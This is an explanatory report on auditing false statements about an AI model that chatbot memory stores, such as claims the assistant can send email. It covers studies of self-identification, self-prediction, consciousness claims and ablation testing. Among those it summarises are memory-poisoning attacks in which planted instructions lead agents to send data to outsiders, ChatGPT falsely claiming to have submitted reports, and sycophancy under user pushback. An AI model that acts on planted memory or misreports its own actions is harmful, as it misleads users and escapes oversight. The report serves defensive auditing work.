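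Memory may be especially likely to reinforce false beliefs about the model, because many users have few other sources of information about it. A user can check a chatbot's claim about vaccines with a doctor, but will probably ask ChatGPT itself whether it can alert OpenAI's staff. If the answer draws on a memory entry created from the user's own remark, ChatGPT will repeat that remark as if it were knowledge about itself.

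## Deciding whether a statement about the model is false

A chatbot's answer about itself might just repeat what the user once told it, so an auditor has to check the claim elsewhere. Better sources exist for most practical claims, such as which company made the model or whether it can send email.

### What to check a statement against

An auditor can start with a short fact sheet about the assistant the user talks to. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, wrote such sheets to test how 16 models describe themselves. The one for Qwen3.5-Plus gave its name, its developer (Alibaba's Tongyi Lab) and the company's country. For a memory audit, the sheet also needs facts that differ between users and sessions.

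| Fact | Where to find it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Model menu, release notes | An upgrade, or the user's choice of another model |
| Developer of the model and maker of the product | The companies' documentation | A product's move to a different model |
| Tools and permissions | Tool list in the context, settings for connected apps | The user or an administrator connects an app or withdraws permission |
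| Memory features | Memory settings, help pages | The user turns a feature off or opens a temporary chat |
| How much of the thread the model can read | The developer's documentation | A very long conversation |

The statement "The assistant can see everything in this chat" can become false partway through a chat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced edition of the company's public rules for model behavior, explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model to process. It prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what it has dropped.

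According to the same edition, a system or developer message lists the tools available to the model. Users usually can't see these messages, so an outside auditor may need a harmless test. To test email access, the auditor could ask the assistant to send a message to an address the auditor controls, then check the inbox. The assistant's reply alone is weak evidence, since ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had submitted reports it never sent. If the message arrives, the assistant can send email in that session. If it doesn't, the cause could be a temporary fault, so the auditor should also check the settings.

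A transcript is also a poor guide to what an assistant can do. Moore and colleagues had Gemini label messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities. Gemini's agreement with human readers was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers' agreement with one another was only 0.45. None of these readers saw a list of the chatbot's tools, which may explain part of the disagreement.

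Fact sheets can contain mistakes too. Krishna and Jain's sheets list MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, as based in Beijing, but its headquarters are in Shanghai. The error probably didn't affect their results, because they asked models only for the country.

### How the same sentence can be true and false

An auditor has to judge a memory entry for a particular product, model version, set of permissions and date, most of which the entry usually leaves out. For example, "The assistant can send email" is false in a chat with no email tool. It is still false if the teacher from the earlier example connects an email account but only lets the assistant read messages. It becomes true when the teacher allows sending, and false again when the teacher withdraws permission. Even on the same evening, it could be true in an agent program and false in a phone app that runs the same model.

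Model names go out of date in a similar way. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). During a rollout, an entry that names the previous model can be true for one user and false for another. A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists "daybreak-blue-latest" among the new names for August 7, and developers normally use "latest" for a label that they will point at newer versions. Daybreak is OpenAI's program for approved cybersecurity defenders, so a claim about what the assistant will help with may also be true in one account and false in another.

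The word "assistant" can refer to the model, the product or a character. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI defined it as the entity that a user or developer interacts with, and used it as a near synonym for "model". The October 2026 edition calls the model GPT instead, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The ambiguity especially affects claims about origins. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model, "A start-up made the assistant" is true of the app but false of the model. People outside OpenAI can also create "custom GPTs" within ChatGPT, so a user's cousin might have made the version that the user talks to.

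### Why asking the model is a weak check

If an auditor asks the model "Can you send email?", they should use a temporary chat to keep the false entry out of the context. The model can then check its tool list, if the product supplies one, but it has to rely on training for other facts about itself.

Krishna and Jain tested how models identify themselves when the context gives few clues. Most of their system prompts contained only "You are a helpful assistant." They used 12 prompts to ask indirectly about the model, its developer or the developer's country. For example, they asked how a museum label about the model would read in 50 years. They started ten conversations with each prompt and asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions if the model avoided answering. Models that couldn't process images received only the nine text prompts.

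Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the fact sheets. If *w* is the number of conversations with a direct wrong claim, *h* the number with a wrong claim that was hedged or part of a role-play, *c* the number with a correct identity and *n* the number with no clear identity, then

strict error rate = *w*/(*w* + *h* + *c* + *n*).

The lenient rate adds *h* to the numerator. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rates, at 82% strict and 96% lenient, followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74% and 92%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B had rates near zero. When a model named the wrong company, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The strict rate was much lower in some newer versions, falling from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi.

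Krishna and Jain designed the prompts to draw out mistakes and expected models to do adequately when asked directly, so these rates don't show how often models misidentify themselves in ordinary use. They also found that the judge separated direct claims from hedged ones inconsistently. The lenient rate avoids that problem, but it includes answers given as part of a story, such as the detective film in one prompt. Still, the results show that a model's confident answer about its identity can be wrong even when no user has planted the error.

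Models are also poor at describing how they behave. This affects entries such as "The assistant never gives in when the user is wrong," which can't be checked against a fact sheet. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured the behavior of 12 model versions on nine tests, including tests of sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many exam subjects when a user objected. They compared these rates with several kinds of prediction. The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behavior.

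| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, with its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Its prediction about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | +0.35 |
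| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

The models' predictions seemed to reflect some information about AI assistants in general but very little about themselves in particular. On the sycophancy test, for example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The predictions were also biased in the models' own favor, with estimates for harmful behaviors about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

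Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text, and that nothing in training rewards them for tracking their own habits. They found no detectable improvement in the frontier models they tested, although the uncertainty was large enough to hide a small one. Their results concern tendencies in behavior, so they are little evidence about whether a model can read out a tool list. But a model's claim that it would never do something is poor evidence that it wouldn't, and an auditor who cannot test the behavior directly would do better to use measurements of similar models.

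### What developers want models to say about themselves

Developers publish rules for how their models should talk about themselves. An auditor can use these rules to learn what a developer intends, but a model may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow the spec.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its release notes. Both changes are relevant to the teacher's question about the letter, because the teacher assumes the assistant has an ability it lacks.

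On October 29, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new subsection covers how memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. A memory entry can be good evidence of what a user wants, but a user's preference for having email sent overnight does not mean the assistant can send it.

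Anthropic publishes a similar document, a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its rule that Claude may play another AI persona but must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. A memory entry that records a chosen name is therefore harmless, but an entry such as "Orin is a human and should say so" conflicts with the rule. An auditor should also check that the rules apply to the model being audited, because *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit the constitution.

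### Claims about consciousness

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not produce messages that misconstrue their sentience, mainly because of the harm this can do. In the chat logs they read, users' beliefs about sentience came before other delusions, such as supposed scientific discoveries made with a conscious machine. They answer the objection that such conversations can be safe, for example in fiction, with the case of a fiction writer who came to believe in a character. However, they count any claim or hint of consciousness as a message that "misrepresents" sentience, so they assume that these claims are false.

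Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Fortune, 2026). According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude's interests matter morally, and it thinks some questions about AI sentience may never be fully answered.

OpenAI separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to users. It regards the first question as scientifically unanswerable for now, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*. An earlier edition of the Model Spec replaced a categorical denial of consciousness with uncertainty, as Diacoumis noted in *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October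 2026 edition philosophically similar to the previous one, so the newer edition probably keeps this position.

None of these positions supports a chatbot telling a user "I am conscious" as a plain fact. They differ more over whether it may deny being conscious. Moore and colleagues' recommendation would allow a chatbot to say that it is certainly not conscious, but on Anthropic's view that also claims too much.

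The model's own answer can't resolve this disagreement, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which traced statements about consciousness through the training of small open models. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the finished version of one model, OLMo 2, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. A request for a one-word answer without hedging produced 15 denials and 9 claims of consciousness. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with details such as walking by a river or jogging through a park.

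The training data helps explain the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens, or pieces of words, in text that closely matches OLMo 2's general training text. It appeared about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues later used to train the model to act as an assistant. The people who selected those dialogues had no way to check whether the model was conscious.

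Šekrst proposes three conditions that a model's report about its inner states must meet to count as evidence:

1. The answer stays the same when the question's framing changes.
2. "I" refers to the system that is answering.
3. Either training did not install the answer as a default, or the answer changes when researchers alter an internal state that they identified without relying on such answers.

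People's reports of their sensations can meet this standard because they vary with the strength of the stimulus. In Šekrst's experiments, neither the models' claims to be conscious nor their denials met it.

The study covers models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may give steadier answers. Šekrst also discusses work by Berg and colleagues, who suppressed internal features linked to deception and role-play and found that models claimed experience more often. This could mean that models are performing when they deny experience, but Šekrst replies that those claiming it may instead be drawing on human self-descriptions from their training text, without treating them as a performance. In the most promising experiment that Šekrst cites, Lindsey of Anthropic inserted known concepts into models' activations, and the most capable Claude models reported them about 20% of the time.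 This suggests that a model's report can sometimes depend on an internal state, but the experiment tested concepts, not feelings.

An auditor can judge how well a statement is supported without deciding whether any model is conscious. The entry "The assistant is conscious" treats an open question as settled, usually on the basis of a user's impression or a chatbot's reply. "The assistant is not conscious" has the same weakness if its only source is a chatbot's denial. Someone may have good independent reasons to doubt that current models are conscious, and Šekrst's argument does not weaken them, but a memory store does not need to record an answer. The auditor can check the entry "The user believes the assistant is conscious" by asking the user.

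Some contested claims also have parts that an auditor can check. "The assistant gets lonely when the user logs off" suggests that the model waits for the user to return. In an ordinary chat, the model does no work on the thread between messages, apart from background tasks such as updating memory. This makes the waiting implausible, but leaves open whether the model feels anything while it writes a reply. An auditor can check "The assistant woke up in March" against the release notes, which may show that the product switched models that month.

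### Verdicts for eight sample entries

The table assumes an ordinary ChatGPT account in December 2026, with memory on and no email tool connected. In the table, "correct" means to replace a false statement with a true one, and "reword" means to restore a missing source or limit while keeping what is accurate.

| Entry | Verdict | Reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user calls the assistant Orin. | True | Users can choose a name, and the entry makes no claim about what the assistant is. | Keep |
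| The assistant is GPT-4o. | Outdated | OpenAI has retired that model. | Correct, with the current name and the date |
| The user's cousin secretly created ChatGPT. | False | OpenAI developed ChatGPT. | Delete |
| The assistant sends the user's emails overnight. | False in this account | It has no tool for sending email. | Correct |
| The assistant remembers every past chat. | Partly true | ChatGPT can draw on past chats, but it may leave out details and does not search them for every reply. | Reword |
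| The assistant is conscious. | Contested | No agreed test exists, and a chatbot's answer cannot settle the question. | Reword as the user's belief |
| The assistant is Captain Vale, who guards the northern lighthouse. | Unclear | This may be a role in the user's novel, but the entry does not mention a novel. | Ask, then reword if it is a role |
| The assistant is free of its rules with this user. | False | A user's remark cannot remove limits that OpenAI sets. | Delete |

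A small change in the facts could change several of these verdicts. If the cousin built a custom GPT, the auditor should replace the third entry with a statement that the cousin made that version. If the user connected an email account, the verdict on the fourth entry would depend on whether the assistant had permission to send messages and did so overnight.

The last entry needs care because users can change some of a model's behavior. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the default against swearing, so "The assistant may swear with this user" could be accurate. OpenAI calls such defaults guidelines, the lowest level of its rules. It wrote that personalization in its own consumer products should never override anything above that level. The user may have seen the assistant break a stricter rule and concluded that it was free of all of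 them. That may well have happened, but it would mean the model failed to follow a rule that still applies.

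## Finding false entries and measuring their effect

An auditor must check whether a memory entry such as "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight" is false, and whether it changes what the assistant tells the user. A model may ignore a false entry, or make the same false claim without one. Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of memory entries about the assistant itself. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, usually on entries about users, and the other steps follow from how memory systems work.

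| Step | What the auditor does | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Finds every place from which text can reach the model | Inferred from how products store text |
| 2. Extract | Picks out each claim about the model | Tested for other content, such as health data |
| 3. Compare | Checks each claim against a fact sheet for that account | Tested on models' answers about themselves, not on entries |
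| 4. Trace | Finds who made the claim, when and in what words | Tested on ChatGPT's older saved memories |
| 5. Ablate | Asks the same questions with and without the suspect entries | Tested on single entries about users |
| 6. Repeat | Audits again after the system next rewrites its memory | Inferred from how that rewriting works |

### From the whole store to a list of claims

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests asking where the information is stored and how the product reuses it, instead of "does the model remember me?" For an assistant, the auditor should check custom instructions, saved entries, the memory summary, old chats that the product can search, and project files. An agent may also have a persona file. The auditor should also ask about text that the user keeps elsewhere and pastes into new chats, since the product's records won't list it.

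The surest way to complete the list is to read the full context that the model received, but usually only the provider or the owner of a self-hosted agent can do that. Other auditors can save a harmless invented fact, such as a name for a houseplant, in one place at a time and ask about it in a new chat. If the assistant gives the name, text from that place can reach the model. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the product may not have retrieved the entry.

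The auditor has to split each entry into separate claims, including implied ones, before comparing them with the fact sheet. Searching only for sentences that begin with "The assistant" would miss some claims about the model. For example, the entry "The user leaves letters to parents with the assistant, which sends them overnight" is about a teacher's habits, but it also implies that the model can send letters overnight.

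A language model can do the first pass, but the auditor should check its work on a sample labeled by people. Dash and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 74% accurate on personal data, and the two researchers who checked it agreed with each other 88% of the time. They worked from a legal definition. An auditor looking for implied claims about the assistant would have to write a definition first.

### Tracing an entry to its source

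Dash and colleagues could trace ChatGPT's entries to users' messages because the exports link each record to the one before it. These links identify the message that triggered an entry, but they may not reveal earlier messages or memories that shaped its wording.

An auditor also has to preserve evidence when preparing the chat logs. Moore and colleagues explain that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, because editing a message or regenerating a reply creates a new branch. To get a readable transcript, they kept one branch and left out messages marked as hidden. That was reasonable for studying what users saw, but an auditor should keep every branch and all hidden messages, because a user may have edited away the sentence that led to an entry.

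Summaries are harder to trace because one sentence can combine many conversations. Ding and colleagues propose a test for agents that scores how a system changes and repairs its records, as well as the quality of its answers. In their pilot, they found that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information such a test needs. If the software kept no link to the original messages, the auditor can search the old chats for similar statements, but a match is only a likely source.

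Finding the source of a claim doesn't show that the claim deserves belief. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separate evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influences it. They write that a false memory "can cause an action while supporting nothing". If the assistant reports a letter as sent because of the teacher's own remark, the remark explains the reply but isn't evidence that the letter went out, as a record in the sent folder would be.

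### What retrieval logs reveal

The auditor next needs to establish whether the model received the entry when it wrote a particular reply. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied when an agent's log of tool calls can show this. In the attacks he tested, an outsider plants an instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent later sends information to the outsider.

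Whether a log shows the agent looking up a planted instruction depends on how the memory reaches the model. When the agent had to use a tool to look up the instruction, it did so before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks that Leong counted. When software inserted the instruction into the context automatically, attacks succeeded without a lookup. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the log showed a lookup in all 80 successful attacks where the agent had to retrieve the instruction, and in none of the 141 where it was inserted automatically.

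Assistants also differ in how they load memory. Claude's searches of past chats appear as tool calls, while OpenClaw copies its memory files into the system prompt when a session starts. A log of OpenClaw's tool calls could therefore miss a false line that was in the context from the start. The software could also record what it inserts, and Leong notes that standard monitoring tools already have a category for this.

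Even a complete log isn't enough to distinguish harmful uses of memory from ordinary ones. An agent that looks up a colleague's address and sends a requested email takes the same sequence of actions as an agent under attack. Across 13 models, Leong's detector wrongly flagged between 25% and 58% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of the runs it flagged would be attacks. Leong withdrew his earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. Adding a check for outside recipients didn't solve the problem, because it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses.

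Logs are even less informative about good-faith errors, which may involve no unusual action. A log might show that the model received the entry about overnight email before it answered the teacher, but the model could have ignored the entry or made the same mistake without it.

None of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues reviewed tests the whole chain from stored evidence to final action. They also found few systems whose logs would reveal later tampering, which matters if an outside auditor relies on logs supplied by the company. Their search started with 15 chosen works and expanded from there, so they may have missed exceptions.

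### Testing with and without an entry

An ablation test measures whether an entry changes the model's replies. The auditor asks the same questions with the full store and with the suspect entries removed, then counts the replies in each case that state or rely on a false claim about the model. A reply can rely on a false claim without stating it, for example by leaving "send the letter" off a list of the teacher's remaining tasks.

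If *F*(*M*) is the share of such replies with the full store *M*, the effect of a group of entries *G* is

*E*(*G*) = *F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* without *G*).

A positive result means that the entries make false self-descriptions more common. *G* can be a single entry.

The closest published test comes from Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ConMem*. Their program decides whether an assistant should keep a proposed memory by comparing replies written with and without it. It asks three questions about each memory: one to which the memory is relevant, one to which it isn't, and one in which circumstances have changed. For the entry about overnight email, the questions could be:

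- "What do I still have to do before the trip?"
- "Why does soap remove grease?"
- "I've disconnected my email account. Can you still help with the letter?"

One model then judges which reply is better without being told which one used the memory. Another judges whether the memory caused the difference, since two replies can differ for other reasons. When Zhang and colleagues removed this second check, the share of correct decisions fell from 75% to 55%.

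The program was tested on 1,079 memories that real users had marked as worth keeping or not, with invented conversations replacing the users' private ones. It kept 89% of the memories that users wanted but rejected only 39% of the ones they didn't. Its overall accuracy was 75%, only slightly better than the 72% from keeping everything. It rejected 57% of the memories labeled as false but only 13% of those applied in the wrong context.

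The program would need a different standard to catch false claims about the model. Its judges compare replies with the user's past conversations, and the teacher did say that the assistant sends email, so the judges might prefer the reply that reports the letter as sent. An auditor should have the judges compare replies with the fact sheet instead.

The judge should also count false statements rather than ask which reply people prefer. Preference is a poor test of accuracy, since a teacher who wrongly believes the assistant can send email overnight may well prefer a reply that says the letter was sent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the reply written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%. The cases were chosen because memory made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

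### Keeping the comparison fair

*Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) sets out checks for comparing a system with its memory on and off. The researchers make the switch on the server, keep the questions and settings the same, and clear traces of earlier runs. They also send one query with memory on and another with it off, and confirm that the system recalls stored material only in the first. The query with memory on is needed because a store that was not set up properly would also return nothing with memory off. If a run fails any check, they report its result as missing.

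These precautions are difficult to follow in a consumer product. Two hundred test questions about email could create new memories about email, so the auditor would need to restore the same copy of the memory store before each question. Turning off memory may also remove an instruction to personalize replies, which Jain and colleagues suspected of making models more agreeable. Removing only the suspect entries leaves that instruction in place.

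The auditor should repeat the test in long threads as well as new chats. *DelusionEval* gave models real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and varied the number of earlier messages included. With GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points. The study didn't test memory entries, but an entry that seems harmless in a new chat could have more effect after a long conversation. The auditor should use the same thread in every version of the test, so that its effect isn't confused with the entry's.

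### A worked example

Suppose the teacher's store contains these two entries:

- A: "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight."
- B: "The user leaves letters to parents with the assistant, which sends them overnight."

The auditor collects 200 replies with each version of the store. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Version of the store | False self-descriptions | Rate | Drop from the full store, with 95% interval |
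|---|---|---|---|
| Full store | 62 of 200 | 31% | not applicable |
| Without A | 60 of 200 | 30% | 1 point (−8 to 10) |
| Without B | 58 of 200 | 29% | 2 points (−7 to 11) |
| Without A and B | 8 of 200 | 4% | 27 points (20 to 34) |
| No memory at all | 6 of 200 | 3% | 28 points (21 to 35) |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of replies for each, the interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

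The uncertainty is about ±7 points for the full store and the store without both entries, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

An auditor who removed one entry at a time would probably conclude that neither had an effect, because both make the same claim and the model can still find it in the remaining entry. The auditor has to remove both to see the effect. The last row shows that the rest of the store adds little, and that a few errors come from another source, such as the model's own guesses about what it can do.

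Zhang and colleagues test each memory by adding it by itself to an empty context. That method could catch both A and B, since either one is enough to mislead the model, but it could miss entries that mislead only in combination. "The assistant's name is Orin" is harmless alone, and "Orin sends the letters" might refer to a school secretary. Together they could lead the model to believe falsely that it can send letters. A thorough audit would therefore both remove entries from the full store and add them to an empty one.

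Testing every combination of suspect entries quickly becomes impractical, since 20 entries form more than a million possible groups. The auditor can start by removing all the suspect entries at once. If the rate falls, the auditor can put them back one at a time, then in groups that share a subject or a name.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find out where a deleted fact survives. It tests models designed to look up facts in a database, asking about a fact in three conditions: with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted but lookup still on, and with the fact deleted and lookup off. If a model still gives the deleted fact only with lookup on, related records must be supplying it. If it still gives the fact with lookup off, it must have learned it in training. If an assistant still makes a claim with all memory off, the claim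 could come from training, the thread or the system prompt.

The intervals in the table assume that the 200 replies are independent, which may not be true if the auditor asked 40 questions five times each, because the model will err on some questions much more often than on others. If replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 replies would provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval for removing both entries would widen to about 15 to 39 points. Using the same questions for every version of the store would recover some of that precision.

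Leong ran into this problem with a set of tests that contained 50 successful attacks and no exceptions to the predicted order of events. Treating the attacks as independent put the upper limit on the rate of exceptions at 7%, but they came from only 28 distinct setups. Counting setups instead of attacks raised the limit to 12%, above the 10% target he had set in advance. Auditors will usually learn more by asking new questions than by repeating old ones.

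### After the next rewrite

The system may write A and B again after the auditor or the user removes them. A summary process that rereads old chats will find the teacher's original remark, and possibly later messages that assume it is true. The new entry may use different words, such as "The assistant handles evening correspondence", so a search for the old sentence would miss it.

The auditor should keep a copy of the store, wait until the system has updated it, and then extract the claims again and rerun the ablation test. No published study appears to have followed a deleted claim about the model through such an update. A model change is another reason to repeat the audit. Kirgis and colleagues found large changes in GPT-5's behavior within two months.

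### When the classifier is wrong

An auditor with thousands of entries or replies will need software to label them, but the labels can be unreliable for claims that misrepresent an ability, like the one in the teacher's example. Moore and colleagues found weak agreement on such claims, although their paper reports two different sets of scores. The text gives 0.08 between Gemini and human readers and 0.45 among the human readers, while the detailed results give 0.25 and 0.38.

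These scores, known as kappa, correct for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

In the detailed results, Gemini flagged 14 of 20 messages and the human majority flagged 5. The two labels matched on 11 messages, or 55%. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would match 40% of the time, so kappa is (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.25. Gemini found all 5 messages the humans flagged, but its other 9 flags were wrong. In the full set of chat logs, Gemini flagged 83,342 messages for misrepresented abilities, and a large share of those flags may be wrong too.

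Gemini did much better on claims of sentience, where 13 of its 14 flags were right and kappa was 0.89. A reader can usually identify a claim like "I'm self-aware" from its wording, but to judge "I've sent the letter", they need to know which tools the chatbot had and what it did with them. Giving the classifier the fact sheet and the tool log might help more than using a more capable model, though this is untested.

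The rarity of false entries causes a further problem. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 memory entries, of which 1% make a false claim about the model. Its classifier catches 90% of the false claims and passes 95% of the other entries.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about the model | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No false claim | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

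Only 900 of the 5,850 flags (about 15%) are correct. If the provider deleted every flagged entry, it would remove more than five sound entries for each false one. To make half its flags correct without missing more false entries, the classifier would have to leave about 99.1% of the sound entries unflagged.

A cheaper solution is to search first for entries that contain any claim about the assistant. If 5,000 entries do, and they include all 1,000 false ones, the same classifier would flag 900 entries correctly and only 200 wrongly, so about 82% of its flags would be right. This depends on the first search finding implied claims such as the one in entry B. The search would also reduce the cost of using Zhang and colleagues' method, which needs at least 14 model calls per memory, or 1.4 million for the whole set.

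Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. The same advice suits a memory audit, because a person could review 5,850 flagged entries in a few days, but not 100,000.

Classifier errors do less damage in an ablation test, because they affect both sides of the comparison. If the classifier's error rates are the same with and without the suspect entries, then

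measured effect = true effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of false claims it catches and specificity is the share of other replies it passes. With rates of 90% and 95%, a true effect of 27 points would appear as about 23. The test would still identify the harmful pair. But it would put the error rate after removal at about 8% instead of 4%, and more than half of the remaining flags would be mistakes.

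The calculation fails if the classifier applies different standards to replies produced with different versions of the memory store. A classifier that can see the store may be more likely to attribute a problem to memory, as may have happened in *PersistBench*. It should therefore label the replies without any information about which version was used.

### Who can run the audit, and who reads the memories

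The provider is in the best position to run a complete audit. It can see the exact context behind a reply, remove an entry from a test copy, and measure how common a false claim is among its users. But it would have to process a lot of private text. Dash and colleagues found personal data in the memories of 91% of their study's participants, and data from specially protected categories, such as health, in the memories of 54%. Automatic filtering would limit how much employees read, but people would still need to check some of the flagged entries. The provider would also be judging its own product, so an outside reviewer should be able to test the method on memories from users who agree to share them.

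Outside researchers are more independent but see less. They can study donated records, though recent ChatGPT exports seem to leave out memory entries. They can also replay old conversations through an API, but this may not reproduce what happened in the product. When *DelusionEval* replayed donated conversations with GPT-4o, 50% of the new replies showed delusion-linked behavior, compared with 86% of the original replies. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly. The replay also lacked the original system prompts and any memory from other conversations.

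Privacy limits what researchers can share. For *DelusionEval*, software replaced names and other identifying details, and eight team members then checked the conversations by hand. This worked for excerpts of up to 20 messages. The researchers couldn't reliably disguise longer histories, so they kept those private. Even a short memory store is hard to disguise, since a job, a town and an illness may be enough to identify someone. Disguising the text can also affect the test. The researchers worried that the replacement names, some with professional titles, might have let the models detect that they were being tested.

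An audit on the user's own device exposes the least information to other people. Someone who runs an agent such as OpenClaw can copy its memory files, delete the suspect lines from the copy and compare the agent's replies with each version. If the model runs on a company's server, the company still receives the test questions and the memories sent with them. ChatGPT users can check only the memory they can see, and they can't remove an entry for a test without changing their actual memory.

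The small number of entries makes the classifier's mistakes easier to handle. With 100 entries, one of them false, the classifier described above would produce about six flags, which the user could read in a minute. But the user may have supplied the false claim. A teacher who is sure that the assistant sends email overnight will probably dismiss the one correct flag, unless the program also shows that the assistant has no tool for sending email.

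## Limiting what is written and repairing what is stored

An entry such as "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight" may shape weeks of replies before an audit finds it. A product could instead keep the claim out of memory when the user makes it, or save it in a form that is easy to correct later. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on the security of AI agents and finds much stronger work on attacks than on keeping persistent memory sound. Researchers designed most of the tested defences to stop outsiders, and some of these defences would protect a user's sincere mistake.

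### Sorting remarks before saving them

A memory store that keeps everything in one list handles a nickname, a line from a novel and a guess about the model's abilities the same way. Ding and colleagues suggest asking how each stored item may be used, for example as evidence, as a preference or as a standing policy. Developers could apply this to remarks about the assistant by giving each kind of remark its own field and saving rule.

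| Field | Example | Rule for saving |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The user wants short answers. | Save what the user asks for. |
| Fiction | In the user's novel, the assistant plays Captain Vale. | Save it with the name of the novel. |
| Claim about the model | The assistant sends the user's emails overnight. | Accept only facts from the product's own settings and tool list. |

Users lose little under the strict rule for claims about the model, since the product already has its model's name and list of tools. Sorting is difficult because the system would have to split any remark that mixes a user's habit with a claim about the model. Nobody appears to have tested such fields on claims about the model.

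*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) gives an agent four choices for a possible memory: keep it, use it only for the present task, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. The system should use outside sources to check facts about the world, and ask the user about what they meant. For example, it should check "you send my emails overnight" against the tool list, but ask whether "you're Captain Vale" is a role. Asking the user to confirm the email claim wouldn't help, because they sincerely believe it and would say yes again. The paper tests these choices when an agent is about to reuse a memory, so it does not show how well they would work when the agent is saving one.

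Checking a new claim against the rest of the store is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside source. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a filter that compared new claims with stored records rejected corrections once most of those records were false.

### Keeping the user's doubt in the wording

The wording of an entry can matter more than its stated source. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false note that an employee named Alice was an administrator, then had them decide whether to grant her access requests. When the note was a flat statement, they wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference to four of the models and lowered the rate to 47% for the fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5.

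Expressing doubt in the sentence itself worked much better. With "probably", two models granted nothing and the other three granted 24% to 40%. With "recorded but never verified", all five granted almost nothing. But "reportedly" had no effect on four of them. Putting an "unverified" label beside a confident sentence was also unreliable. An instruction to distrust memory made the models refer every decision to a human, even when the memory was correct.

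Memory software tends to remove useful expressions of uncertainty. In Kwon's tests, the memory tools mem0 and LangMem turned a tentative remark about Alice into a confident one every time. Instructing the memory-rewriting model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty cut wrong decisions from 45% to 10% without making confident statements tentative.

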